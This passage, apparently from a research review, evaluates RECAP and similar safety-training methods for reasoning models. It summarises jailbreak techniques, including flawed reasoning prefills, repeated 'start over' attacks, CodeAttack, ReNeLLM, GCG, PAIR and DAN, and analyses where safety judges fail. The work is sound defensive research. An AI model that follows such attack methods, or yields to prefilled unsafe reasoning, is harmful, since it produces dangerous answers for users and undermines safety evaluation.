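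RECAP gives the model flawed reasoning during training. Its training set has 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that tend to provoke refusals, and 3,000 maths problems. Half of the harmful and harmless requests come with a flawed reasoning trace of up to 500 words. For each harmful request, the 7B distilled R1 model wrote five candidate traces, and Llama Guard picked an unsafe one. For each harmless request, an overcautious version of the same 7B model wrote reasoning that leaned towards refusal. The model being trained has to continue from the flawed trace, and separate models score its final answer for safety or helpfulness.

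RECAP builds on DAPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. For each request, the model writes 16 continuations with rewards R₁ to R₁₆, and each continuation receives the advantage

A_i = (R_i − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Training makes continuations with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If safe answers receive a reward of 1 and harmful ones 0, and 2 of the 16 continuations recover, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Each recovery then has an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If no continuation recovers, DAPO drops the request because it provides no training signal. The model therefore needs some ability to recover before training starts. Even with a 10% refusal rate after an unsafe turn, at least one of 16 independent continuations would recover 81% of the time.

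The objective covers only the tokens after the flawed text. AdvChain's objective also trains the model to write the inserted mistake, which RECAP avoids.

The table shows the share of safe answers, except for XSTest, where it shows the share of harmless requests that the model answered helpfully. The DAPO models were trained with the same data and rewards as RECAP but without flawed traces.

| Test | 8B, original | 8B, STAR-1 | 8B, DAPO | 8B, RECAP | 14B, original | 14B, DAPO | 14B, RECAP |
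|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 57.83% | 77.00% | 96.81% | 99.68% | 68.69% | 99.04% | 99.04% |
| StrongReject with flawed prefill | 45.05% | 59.42% | 79.23% | 98.70% | 49.20% | 80.51% | 98.08% |
| WildJailbreak | 24.40% | 75.50% | 72.90% | 88.75% | 34.40% | 77.60% | 91.65% |
| FORTRESS | 60.83% | 78.49% | 68.86% | 86.84% | 57.91% | 67.85% | 80.17% |
| XSTest | 90.40% | 78.40% | 78.00% | 91.87% | 96.00% | 96.80% | 96.80% |

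On plain StrongReject requests, the two trained 14B models were equally safe. When given a flawed prefill, one answered about 20% of requests unsafely and the other about 2%. This matches the earlier invented example, where two models look almost the same until an attacker supplies an unsafe pivot.

The prefills in this test came from the 1.5B model, while the training prefills came from the 7B model. They are transferred attacks of a kind used in RECAP training, but from a different model in the same family. The source seems to matter little. When Peng and colleagues trained a Qwen3-4B model on flawed traces from a small Llama model, it did as well as one trained on traces from the 7B model.

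### RECAP's own adaptive tests

Peng and colleagues also designed two attacks to target RECAP's ability to correct itself. In one, the attacker writes the whole trace, so the model has to answer without any further reasoning. The 8B RECAP model gave safe answers to 98.08% of StrongReject requests, compared with 70.29% for its DAPO counterpart. The 14B model did so for 96.49%, compared with 73.48% for its counterpart.

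In the other attack, the attacker lets the model recover, tells it to start over and supplies the flawed reasoning again. The table shows the published rates converted to the number of unsafe answers out of 313.

| Rounds | DAPO, unsafe answers | RECAP, unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 4 |
| 2 | 93 | 6 |
| 3 | 95 | 8 |

RECAP remained far safer than DAPO in every round. Peng and colleagues observe that the decline levels off as the rounds continue, which fits DAPO's results. But RECAP's unsafe answers rose by two in each round, and these numbers are too small to tell whether the increase would stop.

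These tests are pivot-aware in the broad sense because they target the step the defence depends on, but they do not search for text that works especially well against RECAP. The flawed reasoning for the repeated attack came from the 1.5B model, and the instruction to start over had the same wording each time. Searching over both the reasoning and the instruction might find more failures. Developers also have less reason than outsiders to keep looking for failures in their own defence.

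The 8B RECAP model failed far more often on attacks through the prompt than when the attacker wrote its whole trace. It gave unsafe answers to between 15% and 21% of CodeAttack prompts, which disguise requests as programming tasks; to 16% of ReNeLLM prompts, which reword requests and embed them in harmless scenarios; and to 12% of GCG prompts. All these rates were well below DAPO's, so the training carried over to attacks without a prefill. Peng and colleagues do not state whether they optimised GCG's text against RECAP or transferred it from another model.

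Two measurements suggest that RECAP does more than train the model to detect where inserted text ends. After a flawed prefill, only 31.1% of first self-corrections came in the first quarter of the model's own reasoning, and 12.0% came in the last quarter. On WildJailbreak, where there is no inserted text, the RECAP model questioned its own reasoning in 74.2% of traces, compared with 43.9% for DAPO.

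The model also needed some practice at starting well on its own. Safety was lower when every harmful request in training had a flawed prefill than when only some did. Prefilling with safe traces was worse than no prefilling, because the model could earn its reward by continuing text that was already safe.

### How reliable are the judges?

When a judge misses a harmful response, the defence can appear to have succeeded. In Zhou and colleagues' check, Llama Guard 3 caught 13 of 19 harmful responses (68%) and GPT-4o caught 17 (89%). If a model gave harmful answers to 20% of requests and the judge raised no false alarms, the measured rate would be about 14% with Llama Guard 3 and 18% with GPT-4o. The detection rates are uncertain because the check included only 19 harmful responses, and their 95% intervals (46% to 85% and 69% to 97%) overlap.

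Missed cases matter less when the judge misses the same share for every model, because the models' ranking stays the same. But training may change the kind of harmful response a model gives, and so change the share the judge misses. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes gave unsafe traces a 4 because they included a disclaimer. If pivot training leads to more responses with disclaimers, the measured harmfulness rate would fall further than the actual harm.

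Peng and colleagues had three people and three automatic judges rate the same 250 responses. The people rated 82.0% of DAPO's responses and 92.8% of RECAP's as safe, and each automatic judge found a difference of about 11 points too. Agreement with the human majority, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.76 and 0.83. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. When about 87% of responses are safe, two judges who label at random in that proportion already agree 77% of the time, so a kappa of 0.83 means about 96% observed agreement. The remaining 4% is small compared with all responses but amounts to almost a third of the unsafe ones. The difference between DAPO and RECAP is therefore more certain than either model's exact rate.

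A judge can also distort training. CRAFT's reward includes the StrongReject score, which Luo and colleagues then use to evaluate it. As a check, they rescored the JailbreakBench results with Llama Guard. On the 8B model, the three methods were practically tied, with harmful answers making up 0.3% of the total for SafeKey, 0.4% for CRAFT and 0.6% for intervened preference optimisation. On Qwen3-4B, CRAFT kept its lead, with 5.1% compared with 10.2% for SafeKey. The check covered only plain requests, so the results under PAP and PAIR may still depend on the judge.

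In the same rescoring, Llama Guard classified 8.2% of the 8B SafeKey model's traces as harmful but only 0.3% of its answers. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 21.2% and 10.2%. Evaluating only the answers would miss most of the 8B model's harmful material. Peng and colleagues judge only the answer, so RECAP's results do not show how safe its traces are. Judging the trace is harder with a long prefill, because the judge must ignore the attacker's text to avoid counting it against the model.

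In an adaptive test, a judge's false alarms accumulate over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly labels 2% of safe responses as harmful, an attack with ten tries has an 18% chance of at least one false success per request, assuming the errors are independent. PAIR and similar methods stop once they register a success, so evaluators should check successes by hand before counting them as failures of the defence.

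### Why static tests are still useful

A static test needs only one response per item, and anybody can repeat it on another model. Other groups could therefore check SafeKey on base models its developers had not used. An optimised attack takes many more model calls, and its result depends on the tester's skill and budget. If two teams attack two defences separately, one attack may succeed more often because of differences between the teams rather than between the defences.

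Static tests also allow precise comparisons because every model is tested on the same items. On the prefilling test, the 8B SafeKey model failed 15 items and the fine-tuned model failed 29. If all 15 were among the 29, comparing the models item by item would narrow the 95% interval for the difference in failure rates from about 2–21 percentage points to about 6–17.

In Jeung and colleagues' results, SAFEPATH was the safest of the seven models by a wide margin under both DAN and PAIR, so DAN's fixed prompts were enough to identify the best model. The fixed prompts were misleading about the others. Task Arithmetic and Negative Preference Optimization looked much safer than SafeChain under DAN, but results on 80 requests under PAIR did not distinguish the three.

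Static tests become less informative once developers train on similar material. SAFEPATH's harmful training prompts came from WildJailbreak, which later studies also used to test it. Researchers can partly offset this by publishing attacks they optimised on a defended model, so that others can replay them with little compute. For any other model, these are transferred attacks, and a low success rate would again show only that those particular attacks failed.
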